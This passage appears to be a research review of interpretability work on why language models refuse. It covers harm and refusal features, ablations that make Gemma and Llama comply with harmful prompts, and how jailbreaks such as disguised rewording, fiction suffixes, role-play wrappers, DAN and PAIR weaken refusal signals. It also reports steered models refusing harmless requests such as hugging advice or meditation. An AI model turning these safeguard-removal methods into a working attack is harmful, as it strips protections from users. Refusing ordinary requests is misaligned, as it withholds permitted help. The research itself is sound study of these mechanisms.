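The first prompt was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". Without steering, Gemma gave cheerful advice under the heading "From Awkward to Awesome". The five features with the highest scores concerned sexual content, sexual violence, domination, pursuit and military attacks. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature, Gemma apologised and refused. It said that sexually explicit content goes against its guidelines, though the prompt had not mentioned sex.

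Four of the five features with the most negative scores fit a harmless reading of the same request. They were for social gestures, farewells, greetings and receiving visitors, while the fifth was for software notifications. So for this prompt, the scores roughly separate innocent interpretations of a hug from sinister ones.

In the second prompt, a user asks how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and in the third, a user asks how to get a client to pay for a service. The table shows the reasons Gemma gave for refusing after different additions, including the refusal direction.

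| Request | Added to the prompt | Gemma's grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| Hugging | Sexual violence | Harm to another person, with a helpline number |
| Hugging | Domination | A hug without consent is assault |
| Hugging | Refusal direction | Consent and cultural differences |
| Laboratory | Death | Infection, contamination and death |
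| Laboratory | Infectious disease | A "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| Laboratory | Refusal direction | Serious illness from bacteria |
| Payment | Scam | Scamming people is illegal |
| Payment | Hiding | Concealing where money came from |
| Payment | Fake | Defrauding someone is illegal |
| Payment | Refusal direction | Pressuring or manipulating a client |

The payment prompt gives the clearest result. Adding the scam feature made Gemma refuse to explain "how to scam people", which the prompt had not asked for. With the refusal direction instead, Gemma still described the request correctly and acknowledged that charging for a service is legitimate. These results fit the idea that the scam feature changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes it refuse.

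The laboratory prompt is less convincing evidence, since the refusal direction alone also produced warnings about dangerous bacteria. A feature for apocalyptic themes had to be set to 1.5 times its usual maximum, and the resulting reply was an odd denial that anyone could create a bacterium that causes a global pandemic.

Lee et al. also added randomly chosen features to the hugging prompt, and these changed $R$ less than the top three features did. That makes it unlikely that Gemma refuses whenever something disturbs layer 5.

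### Are the stated reasons evidence?

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses the text of the refusals as evidence, and a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the study appeared, objected to this. The commenter argued that a model seems to decide to refuse, write "I'm sorry", and only then come up with a justification. In the commenter's example, researchers steered a model into refusing to explain how to make a teddy bear, and it gave absurd reasons. On this view, the stated reason is circumstantial evidence at best, and the argument has to rest on the gradient.

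Arditi agreed that such reasons often don't reflect the real cause, but replied that in this case they matched the features his team had added. The match is real, but it has another possible explanation. A sexual-content feature added to every token of the prompt remains available to later layers, including those that determine the words of the reply, so it could make the model write about sex whether or not it also caused the refusal. Adding the feature while removing the refusal direction would help separate the two effects. If Gemma then wrote a sexual hugging strategy, the feature would have changed the topic independently of the refusal direction.

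One of the top features for the laboratory prompt, number 2213, had a vague label about complex causes and effects, and Lee et al. listed it as uninterpretable. The commenter read the passages that activate it and described it as a complicated process "leading to a dramatically bad outcome", such as cancer or poisoning. Arditi agreed. It makes sense for such a feature to push towards refusal, but searching the labels for crime or violence would have missed it.

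The study came out of a two-week research sprint and has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They picked layer 5 arbitrarily, as a layer that was neither very early nor close to layer 15, and summing over tokens hides which word in the request matters. They also wrote the three prompts by hand to fall near the border between compliance and refusal. Arditi called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method is sensitive to phrasing even near the border. He doesn't expect the top features to be very interpretable for prompts further from it. The results show that harm features can tip a borderline request into refusal, but they provide little evidence about the plainly harmful requests that refusal training is mainly for.

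### Separating harm features from refusal features

Yeo and colleagues started with plainly harmful requests. From CatQA's 11 categories, they kept the seven in which the models refused more than 80% of the time: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. This leaves out the harmful requests that the models often answer, although the researchers hoped their work would help explain such failures.

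For each of the seven categories, they used their combination of similarity and attribution to pick 20 features. In Gemma 2 2B, 7 features appeared in all seven sets, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 10 did. That is far more overlap than chance would produce. Two random picks of 20 from Gemma's 260 candidates would share about 1.5 features on average, and seven random picks would almost never all share a feature.

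Yeo et al. guessed that features common to every kind of harm are tied more to refusal than to any particular harm. To test this, they suppressed the common features while holding the rest of the set at its normal strength, and then did the reverse. Suppressing the common features weakened refusal more in every category. The researchers were surprised that this held even against the remaining features from the category being tested. The number of features can't explain the difference, because Gemma's 7 common features had more effect than the other 13. Yeo et al. therefore named the common features refusal features and the rest harm features.

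"Harm feature" is a loose name for the remaining features. Some of them appeared in several of the seven categories, but not all, and often concerned broad ideas such as violence, legal terms or consequences. Yeo et al. speculate that there may be a longer chain, from harm to legality to consequences to refusal, but they did not test it. The harm features align with the refusal direction almost as closely as the refusal features do, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 compared with 0.23. This is partly because the shortlist would have excluded a feature for fraud that pointed in a different direction, however much it contributed to refusal.

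The sets also capture some refusals better than others. In both models, suppressing all 20 features had the least effect on requests in the adult content and child abuse categories. Yeo et al. attribute this to how extreme those requests are.

### Which comes first?

The comparison could not show whether the harm features feed into the refusal features or have nothing to do with refusal. Holding the refusal features at their normal strength makes these possibilities hard to tell apart, because it blocks the route by which harm features would be expected to affect refusal.

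So Yeo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the refusal features were free to change. They multiplied the harm features by a negative number and measured the refusal features on the chat-template tokens at the end of the prompt. If $A$ is the activity of the refusal features, the suppression rate is

$$\Delta A = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{harm suppressed}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

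A drop from 10 to 5.2, for example, gives 0.48. They also recorded how much the probability of the reply beginning with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell. As a control, they did the same with random sets containing 100 times as many features. The figures below are averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
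|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity in both models. The random-feature control is weaker than its size suggests, because the intervention affects only active features, and 1,000 features drawn evenly from the Llama Scope dictionaries would include only one or two that are active on any one token. Even so, the random features had a noticeable effect on Llama, which Yeo et al. found more sensitive to intervention in general.

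A simple account is that dangerous words in a request activate harm features, which then activate refusal features at the end of the prompt. Token order supports this, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A harm feature active on a word in the request can therefore influence refusal features on the closing template tokens, but they can't influence it. Yeo et al. also looked for the words on which their harm features mattered most and found that the features' labels often fit those words. In one example, features for risky behaviour had their largest effect on the word "overdosing".

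However, the experiment suppressed the harm features on every token, including the template tokens, where they also tend to be strong. This allows for a less interesting explanation. An encoder calculates the raw strength of refusal feature $k$ by taking the dot product of the activation with a set of weights $\mathbf{w}_k$. Multiplying harm feature $h$ by $c$ on the same token changes that raw strength by

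$$(c-1)\,f_h\,(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{v}_h)$$

without the model doing anything in between. Whenever $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $\mathbf{v}_h$ overlap and $c$ is negative, the refusal feature falls. The overlap may be small for any one pair, but the effects of ten or more features add up. Random features would not reveal the problem, because they have no particular reason to overlap with the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features only on the words of the request would give a cleaner result, since attention would then have to carry the whole effect to the end of the prompt.

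The size of the effect also calls for caution, because multiplying a feature by a negative number both removes it and pushes the activation the opposite way, into states the model may rarely reach in normal use. Setting the harm features to zero would probably have reduced refusal activity by less than half. The experiment is still good evidence that harm features contribute to refusal features, and it fits the hugging study, in which adding harm features made the model refuse. It remains uncertain how much of an ordinary refusal comes about this way.

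### How Gemma and Llama differ

Gemma and Llama had almost the same suppression rate, but the probability of "I" fell almost twice as far in Gemma. Similarly, in the first experiment, suppressing the harm features while holding the refusal features at their normal strength had little effect on Llama's refusals and more on Gemma's. Harm features in Gemma therefore seem able to influence the reply without going through the seven refusal features.

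Yeo and colleagues reach the same view from their work on jailbreaks, suggesting that harm features may also influence refusal directly. Jailbreaks changed Gemma's harm features more than Llama's, mostly on the final template tokens. Another possibility is that Gemma's harm features act through refusal features that the search missed, since it kept only 20 features per category and counted only those found in all seven categories.

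### The same split without a dictionary

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also found that harm and refusal are separate, using averages of raw activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. This suggests that the separation doesn't come only from the way Yeo et al. sorted their features. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.

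They calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. To test the difference, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The right answer is "No" for a harmless request about killing the lights in a room. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. This is stronger evidence of a separation than a comparison of refusal rates, because the two directions push the answer in opposite ways.

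Zhao and colleagues also used CatQA and found a pattern much like the one in the dictionaries. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. The figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. So the model represents refusal in mostly the same way across categories, even though its representation of harmfulness varies with the kind of harm.

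Steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but worked much less well on Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao et al. suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to produce a refusal. They also found that removing the template tokens after the instruction cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and took this as a sign that the refusal signal may not form until those tokens. Yeo et al. saw a similar drop in their two models but attributed it mainly to the unfamiliar format. Like Zhao et al., though, they found that refusal features become much weaker without the template tokens.

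Yeo et al.'s harm features often respond to particular dangerous words, while Zhao et al.'s measure of harm is something closer to a judgement of the whole request. Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about finance. Zhao et al. found that, at the end of the instruction, the model mostly represented harmless requests of this kind as harmless, even when it refused them. A word like "strangle" may therefore trigger refusal even when the model doesn't represent the request as harmful.

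### Refusals that depend on more than harm

Models also differ in how much besides harm affects the decision to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment swapped part of the activations between the two requests in each pair, starting with a single direction for harm and widening to a set of directions for moral content. Swapping more directions increasingly affected the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone had achieved.

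In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusals did depend on broader moral content. This result comes from a consistency check across four models, which carries less weight than the main experiment. If it holds, a list of harm features would not fully explain what sets off refusal in Llama. The result would also fit Yeo et al.'s finding that some of the features they called harm features concern legality and consequences.

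Models refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is unclear or asks for something the model cannot do. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of these other requests. Something other than a harm signal must therefore be able to trigger refusal. The paper's feature analysis could not identify this trigger because it covered only the token just before the reply.

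These other refusals still have much in common with safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with safety refusals, using closely matched prompts, and found that they share a dominant direction. What the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. The paper describes refusal as a shared commitment to decline, which the model then fills in according to the reason for refusing.

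## How many features carry refusal?

Yeo and colleagues fixed the number of features at 20 per prompt, so their experiments can't show how many features are needed for a refusal. Prakash and colleagues, who share some members with that team, let the number vary. Using 861 harmful prompts, they searched the Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries in three stages, looking for sets of features whose ablation makes the model comply.

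1. Candidates: for each prompt, collect the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer. Enlarge the pool until ablating all of it produces a reply that the HarmBench classifier judges harmful.
2. Pruning: go through the pool in small random groups, and keep a group only if it clearly changes the probability that the reply begins with "I". Repeat with different groupings and keep the features that survive every time.
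3. Interactions: model how pairs of features act together, and use the result to find relevant features outside the pruned set.

After pruning, the search returned 2,538 distinct features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Ablating them made Gemma comply with 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%. Before ablation, Llama complied with 71 prompts and Gemma with 4, so the ablation overcame roughly two-thirds of Llama's refusals.

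### What the counts measure

Gemma's total is over 23 times Llama's, but the totals are not a reliable comparison of how many features carry refusal in each model. A feature is counted if it mattered on even one prompt, and the two searches had very different limits. The researchers used only the smallest pool for Llama because ablating larger ones turned its output into gibberish, while Gemma's pool could grow much larger.

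The refusal direction is the same for every prompt, so Llama's candidate features were too. The paper's description suggests there were exactly 110 of them. If so, the total after pruning equals the number of candidates, and every candidate mattered on at least one prompt. On the same reading, Gemma's 2,538 features are about nine-tenths of the largest pool its search allowed. Both totals therefore mostly reflect how many candidates the search allowed. The number of features needed for one refusal would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

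*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* has a similar problem. For each of its 11 kinds of refusal, it listed the 1,000 features in a layer of Gemma 2 9B that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. The paper calls these features a shared core, yet ten features were enough to steer the model into refusing. The core may also be smaller than those counts, because only some tens of features are active on any one token. Fewer than 1,000 features could differ between the two sets of prompts, and the rest of each list would then be features tied at no difference.

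### Why so few of the labels mention harm

A minority of the features that Prakash and colleagues found in each model concern harm. In their appendix's breakdown for Llama, 14 of the 110 labels concern violence, safety or sex, 26 concern punctuation or programming, and 59 fit no group. On Gemma, they found 76 labels about harm, violence or safety, 436 about programming and 182 about law. They write that a majority of the features in both models concern programming and punctuation, but by this count that is too strong for Llama.

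They offer two explanations. The labels may be misleading because they come from ordinary documents, or the features may represent general grammatical structure, which a refusal needs as much as any other text does.

The effect of ablation on other text supports the second explanation for Llama. Ablating the features raised the model's loss on a broad text collection from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. The increase of 0.89 means that Llama typically gave the correct next token only about 40% of its former probability, although the paper calls the increase slight. Some of these features evidently affect predictions unrelated to refusal. Gemma's loss on the same collection rose only from 3.40 to 3.55.

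The pruning rule is a third possible cause. It keeps features that affect the first word of the reply, and when Yeo and colleagues ranked features by that effect, they also found features for programming syntax. The rule also keeps or rejects features in whole groups, so an irrelevant feature can be kept because it is grouped with a relevant one, although repeating the process should remove most of these.

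### Silent features

Prakash and colleagues found that many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts where they supposedly mattered. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, because its value is already zero. But when they left the inactive features out of the ablation, many of the refusals came back.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features after pruning | 2,538 | 110 |
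| Silent features among them | 1,656 (65%) | 77 (70%) |
| Prompts answered, ablating all of them | about 284 (33%) | about 603 (70%) |
| Prompts answered, ablating only the active ones | 103 (12%) | 372 (43%) |

This is possible because the ablation removes whatever the listed features contribute at any layer. If removing some features in an early layer causes another to activate in a later layer, the ablation removes that one too, provided it is on the list. Otherwise, it stays active and the model may still refuse.

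The researchers call this a hydra effect, a term from a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later layers of a language model partly made up for a disabled layer.

### Modelling pairs of features

The silent features suggested that features depend on one another, so the third stage used a factorization machine, a type of model common in recommender systems. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, its prediction is

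$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} (\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)\, f_i f_j$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear classifier, with a constant and one weight per feature. The last term adds a contribution from every pair of features that are active together. Two thousand features make almost two million pairs, far too many to estimate separately from about a thousand prompts. The model therefore learns a short vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ for each feature (unrelated to its direction in the dictionary) and uses the dot product of two features' vectors as the weight for that pair. If the dot product is 0.5 and the features have strengths of 2 and 3, the pair adds $0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 3$.

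Prakash and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful prompts from everyday instructions, which it did with 98% accuracy. They then added features whose vectors resembled those of the features they already had. With this larger set, Gemma complied with 31% of prompts and Llama with 57%, more than with the active features alone but less than after pruning. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the missing silent features.

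As a comparison, they ablated the features with the largest weights in a linear probe, which made Llama comply with only 101 prompts. They conclude that refusal features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two methods also differed in how features were chosen. With the factorization machine, they looked for features similar to ones that already worked, whereas with the probe they used only the weights. Both were also trained to recognise harmful prompts rather than refusals, so a strong interaction between two features may be weak evidence of what makes the model refuse.

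### Backup or artefact?

The evidence on Llama suggests that the model doesn't have real backup features, which would take over when the usual ones fail. After the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the inactive ones became active at the fixed tokens that surround the user's request. About 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every prompt.

Attention only carries information forward, and nothing comes before this marker, so its activations are the same whatever the user asks. A feature that comes on there is therefore responding to the ablation, not to a harmful request. It may still affect the reply, since every later token can draw on the marker. On Gemma, the silent features came on at a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity at the opening marker, so the objection is much weaker there.

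The overlap between features that complicated the harm-feature experiment can also make a feature appear to wake up when the model has done nothing. In the toy model from the first section, feature 4 had a raw strength of −1.0, below its threshold of 1.0. Suppose its encoder weights have a dot product of −0.5 with the direction of feature 5, which has a strength of 5. Ablating feature 5 then changes feature 4's raw strength to

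$$-1.0 + (0-1)\times 5 \times(-0.5) = 1.5$$

and feature 4 comes on. The residual stream carries the edit forward, so the same thing can happen in later layers. If feature 4 points partly along the refusal direction, as the candidates do, ablating it as well pushes the model further towards compliance. Leaving it out would bring back some refusals even if the model had no backup at all.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a study of how models judge statements true or false. In four models, including a Gemma and a Llama, they gradually weakened the one or two neurons that carried over half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those moved against it. These 52 had opposed the neurons' signal all along and opposed it less as it weakened,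 which looks like repair although nothing has switched on. If refusal works the same way, a dictionary could make this gradual response look like a switch, because it records nothing for a feature until that feature passes its threshold.

Prakash and colleagues also forced the silent features on at the opening marker while asking harmless questions. At a low strength, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At a higher strength, it said that meditation is illegal and refused to answer, so these features can push Gemma towards refusal. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no".

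A feature that can cause refusal when steered may not normally do so. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes dictionary features that steer strongly when forced on but never activate where their concept is present, so ablating them has no effect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a Gemma Scope feature for unfamiliar names that was thought to make Gemma 2 2B decline to answer. Raising the feature to near the top of its natural range increased how often the model declined by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Pushing it far beyond that range added 12 points.

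Che and Li also found some evidence of redundancy without using a dictionary. When they removed the refusal direction at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. The signal must therefore be available in more than one place, but the copies could all be active before any are removed.

The dormant-backup claim lacks a control for the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used such a control in an image model, replacing each ablation with an equally large change unrelated to what the removed part had computed. Compensation depended on what was removed, not on the size of the change. Prakash and colleagues ablated random active features, but they reported only whether the model then complied. To test the backup claim, they would also need to record whether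 the silent features became active. Until someone does, backup is a reasonable hypothesis for Gemma and a doubtful one for Llama.

### Refusal in whole components

Researchers can also study how concentrated refusal is without using features. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) treated each layer's attention and MLP as separate components and removed the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen components before those outputs entered the residual stream. They started with every component upstream of the layer where they had measured the direction, then dropped the least useful components from this set until the effect began to weaken.

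The table compares changing the remaining components with the usual method of removing the direction from the residual stream at one layer. The last column shows the attack's success rate when only the dropped components were changed.

| Model | Components kept | Share of the usual effect | Success with only the dropped components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 97% | 3.3% |
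| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 91% | 34.6% |

This is stronger evidence than the feature search, because the researchers chose the components on one set of prompts and tested them on 512 others. The same core of 8 to 12 components also recurred across repeated runs on each model. On Gemma 2 2B, the only model in both studies, changing 13 components made the model comply with 78% of harmful prompts, while ablating thousands of features made it comply with 33%. The studies used different prompts and judges, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the feature search missed much of what makes up Gemma's refusal direction.

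Siu and colleagues describe refusal as sparse, even though it involves almost half of Gemma's upstream components. Each component is an entire attention or MLP layer, whose output may contain many features, so 13 components could involve a handful of features or thousands.

The chosen components also account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from many small contributions elsewhere, and the model stops refusing even though these remain. Refusal seems to stop once the signal falls far enough, and several different sets of components or features might lower it that much. In the feature search on Llama, ablating only the features added in the third stage made the model comply in 330 of 372 cases. The same test worked on only 8 prompts on Gemma.

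## What do jailbreaks change among these features?

There are two main hypotheses about how jailbreaks work. One is that the jailbreak stops the model from representing the request as harmful. The other is that the model still represents the request as harmful, but the jailbreak weakens the refusal signal that would normally follow.

Measuring harm features and refusal features separately can test whether a jailbreak hides the harm or only weakens refusal. Hiding the harm should weaken both groups of features, while weakening only refusal should leave the harm features about the same. Yeo and colleagues measured both groups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B under two types of jailbreak.

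### Rewording the request

The first experiment used WildJailbreak prompts that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. Each model gave harmful answers to 70% of them. For comparison, Yeo et al. had GPT-4o restate every prompt so that the harm was plain. Gemma refused 38% of the restated prompts and Llama refused 42%. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. For each pair, they calculated the fraction by which the harm and refusal features were less active on the disguised version than on the plain one.

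The pairing matters because requests about different subjects activate different features, so comparing disguised prompts with unrelated plain ones would have mixed the effect of the disguise with the effect of the subject. The researchers also calculated the fall for prompts whose disguise had failed, which gives an idea of how much rewording changes the features when it doesn't change the outcome.

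| Model | Features | Fall when the jailbreak succeeded | Fall when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. The size of the fall varied a lot between prompts. It was 0.91 for the TikTok request described earlier, but only 0.45 for a prompt that imagined a world where people feed honey to young babies.

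Part of this pattern comes from how the pairs were chosen. In every successful pair, the model refused one version and answered the other, while in the failed pairs it didn't give a harmful answer to either version. Any feature that is reliably stronger when the model refuses would show the same difference, whether or not a drop in that feature caused the model to comply. The refusal figures therefore confirm that these features track the model's decision on a new kind of prompt, but they don't show what changed the decision. The harm features give more evidence about the two hypotheses.

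### Why the two models support different explanations

Llama's harm features hardly changed, which fits the second hypothesis, that the model detected the harm and complied anyway. Gemma's harm features lost about half their activity, so the jailbreaks may have worked partly by preventing the model from detecting the harm.

Yeo and colleagues suggest that the disguised prompts replace harmful verbs, and that dictionary features often depend on particular words. But they found that the large differences came mainly from the closing tokens of the chat template. Those tokens are the same in every prompt, so the drop there must have been in information that attention had carried forward from the request.

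Even in Gemma, the loss of harm features is probably too small to explain the loss of refusal features. When Yeo et al. suppressed the harm features directly, they lowered them several times further than the rewording did, and the refusal features fell by 0.48. If the refusal features fall roughly in proportion to the harm features, a fall of 0.49 in the harm features would lower the refusal features by only about 0.06, less than a tenth of the 0.73 observed. This estimate is crude, because the effect may not be proportional and the search probably missed some harm features, but it suggests that something else also lowered Gemma's refusal features. The failed jailbreaks also suggest that losing harm features isn't enough, since Gemma's harm features fell by 0.30 in them and it still didn't comply.

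The restated prompts are also an imperfect baseline, because they don't always ask for the same thing as the originals. In the TikTok example, GPT-4o's version added that the data collection was unauthorised, so a careful human reader might also find the original less harmful. In such cases, harm features may be weaker because the request is milder, rather than because the model failed to recognise harm.

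The results also cover only a minority of requests, because the models refused fewer than half of the restated prompts. The experiment provides no evidence about requests that the models would have answered in either form. Yeo et al. report percentages but not the number of pairs or any measure of spread. The difference between 0.10 and 0.05 for Llama's harm features could easily be noise.

### Adding a suffix

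In the second experiment, the researchers kept the harmful request unchanged and added a readable suffix that framed it as fiction or satire. They compared the refusal features' activity with and without the suffix, using the same suppression rate they had used to measure the effect of harm features. The full suffixes suppressed refusal features by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Suppressing the harm features directly on the same requests gave 0.50 and 0.49, so the suffixes had a larger effect than direct suppression in Gemma and a smaller one in Llama.

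To find out which words suppressed the refusal features, Yeo et al. added the suffix one token at a time and measured the features after each addition. The change in suppression at each step gives the effect of the newest token. In an example from Gemma, suppression rose sharply when they added the word for fiction. Across all the suffixes, the tokens with the largest effects in Gemma were plausible framing words, but the list for Llama was noisier.

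At each step, the researchers also suppressed the harm features and recorded how much further the refusal features fell. In the Gemma example, this extra fall shrank sharply after the word for fiction. They conclude that some suffix tokens affect refusal features much as suppressing harm features does.

A simpler explanation for the shrinking effect is that the suffix leaves less activity to suppress. Suppose that the refusal features start with an activity of 10 and that suppressing the harm features always halves whatever activity is present. Without a suffix, this removes 5, or 0.50 of the starting activity. After a suffix has lowered the activity to 2.8, it removes only 1.4, or 0.14 of the starting activity, even though the two effects are independent. Only an extra fall well below 0.14 would suggest a shared route.

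The suffix experiment seems to favour the second hypothesis, because the harmful words remain in the prompt. But Yeo et al. don't report how adding a suffix affected the harm features, and attention could still have changed how later tokens represented the request. The suppression figures also aren't limited to suffixes that made the model comply. Nor do Yeo et al. compare them with a neutral suffix of the same length, so some of the suppression might occur after any extra sentence.

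### Does the model still register the harm?

A harmless request inside the same jailbreak is a better control for the effects of extra text. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this control on three model families, including Llama 3.1 8B, without any feature dictionary. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and placed both inside the same four role-play wrappers. They then compared the average difference between harmful and harmless activations with the wrapper, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, to the difference without it, $\mathbf{r}$:

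$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

A score near 1 means the model separates harmful from harmless requests as strongly as before along the original direction, and a score near 0 means this separation is gone. On the tokens of the request, the separation stayed strong even when the wrapper made the model stop refusing. It weakened at the template tokens where the reply begins, more so when the jailbreak overcame a refusal than when the model kept refusing.

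Chowdhury and colleagues then added the lost difference back at those last tokens, and refusals returned. This is causal evidence that the weakened signal affects refusal, which Yeo and colleagues' measurements could not provide. It supports the second hypothesis for role-play wrappers and agrees with Zhao and colleagues' evidence that a jailbroken model can still represent harmfulness.

Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (2026) compared three types by measuring harm and refusal signals along directions in the model's activations. DAN, a wrapper that tells the model to act as an AI without rules, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. With PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, the harm signal became negative while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack lowered both signals, and its prompts produced activations much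 like those of harmless prompts.

This may help explain Gemma's result. The WildJailbreak prompts reword requests to hide the harm, while a role-play wrapper leaves it explicit, so the WildJailbreak prompts are more likely to remove harm features. But this doesn't explain why Llama's harm features persisted under the same type of prompt. Each hypothesis seems to be right about some jailbreaks, and the effect depends on the model as well as the wording.

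### Are there features for jailbreak framing?

If a jailbreak suppresses refusal features, something in the model must respond to the jailbreak. An obvious candidate would be a feature for fiction, role play or hypothetical questions that suppresses the refusal features when active. A researcher who found such a feature could check whether new prompts activate it.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) give the best available list of candidates in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, where they looked for features to use in a defence. They took 2,020 pairs, each with a harmful request on its own and the same request inside one of five wrappers. For each pair, they averaged every feature's strength over the tokens of the request and calculated how much the wrapper changed that average. They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since those changes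 probably come from the template or style, and ranked the rest by how large and consistent the change was.

The paper lists the top 25 features for Llama 3.1 8B, from a Llama Scope dictionary at layer 17. None looks like a feature for jailbreak framing. All 25 were weaker inside the jailbreak wrappers, and only six were active there. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work more by suppressing features that the plain request activates than by introducing new ones.

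The labels give little idea of what was lost. The top feature's label concerns freedom of speech and assembly, and its average strength fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Other labels mention musicians, healthy drinks and Java classes. The musician feature may be more relevant than its label suggests, because many of the passages that activate it mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive topics. Four of the 25 features have no label because Neuronpedia has no text that activates them.

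Some of these features may have little to do with harm. On the plain requests, 21 of the 25 had average strengths between 10.7 and 11.2, a surprisingly narrow range for features that supposedly represent such different things. Something common to all the plain prompts may activate them together, such as the request's position right after the opening of the chat template. A long wrapper would remove that condition whether or not it was a jailbreak. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would show which features respond to the wrapper alone.

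The list is also weak evidence that framing features don't exist, because Assogba et al. measured features only on the words of the harmful request. A role-play feature would probably be strongest on the words that describe the role, and it would appear on the list only if it also stayed active on the request.

An early forum study of Gemma 2B, the first-generation model, found the same pattern in a single feature. Its author looked through the features that were most active as the model began its replies and chose number 14018 because it often appeared when the model refused. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the feature's average strength at the first generated token fell 74%, from 3.65 for the plain versions to 0.96 for the jailbreak versions. The similarity to Yeo et al.'s 0.73 is probably a coincidence, because the model, jailbreaks and measurement were different. The author did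 not search for features that jailbreaks activate, so the study doesn't show whether framing features exist either.

### Features that hold other features down

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked directly for the source of the suppression. They used transcoders, which make it possible to estimate how much each active feature lowers the input to a later one. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the direction of active feature $s$, $a_s$ is its average strength, and $\mathbf{w}_f$ holds the encoder weights of a later feature $f$, the total suppression acting on $f$ is

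$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s:\ \mathbf{w}_f\cdot\mathbf{v}_s<0} \lvert\mathbf{w}_f\cdot\mathbf{v}_s\rvert\, a_s$$

The sum leaves out features whose overlap with $f$ is positive or very close to zero. In the toy example from the previous section, feature 5 has a strength of 5 and an overlap of −0.5 with feature 4, so it contributes 2.5. A feature can therefore be inactive because the prompt does nothing to activate it, or because other features keep it below its threshold.

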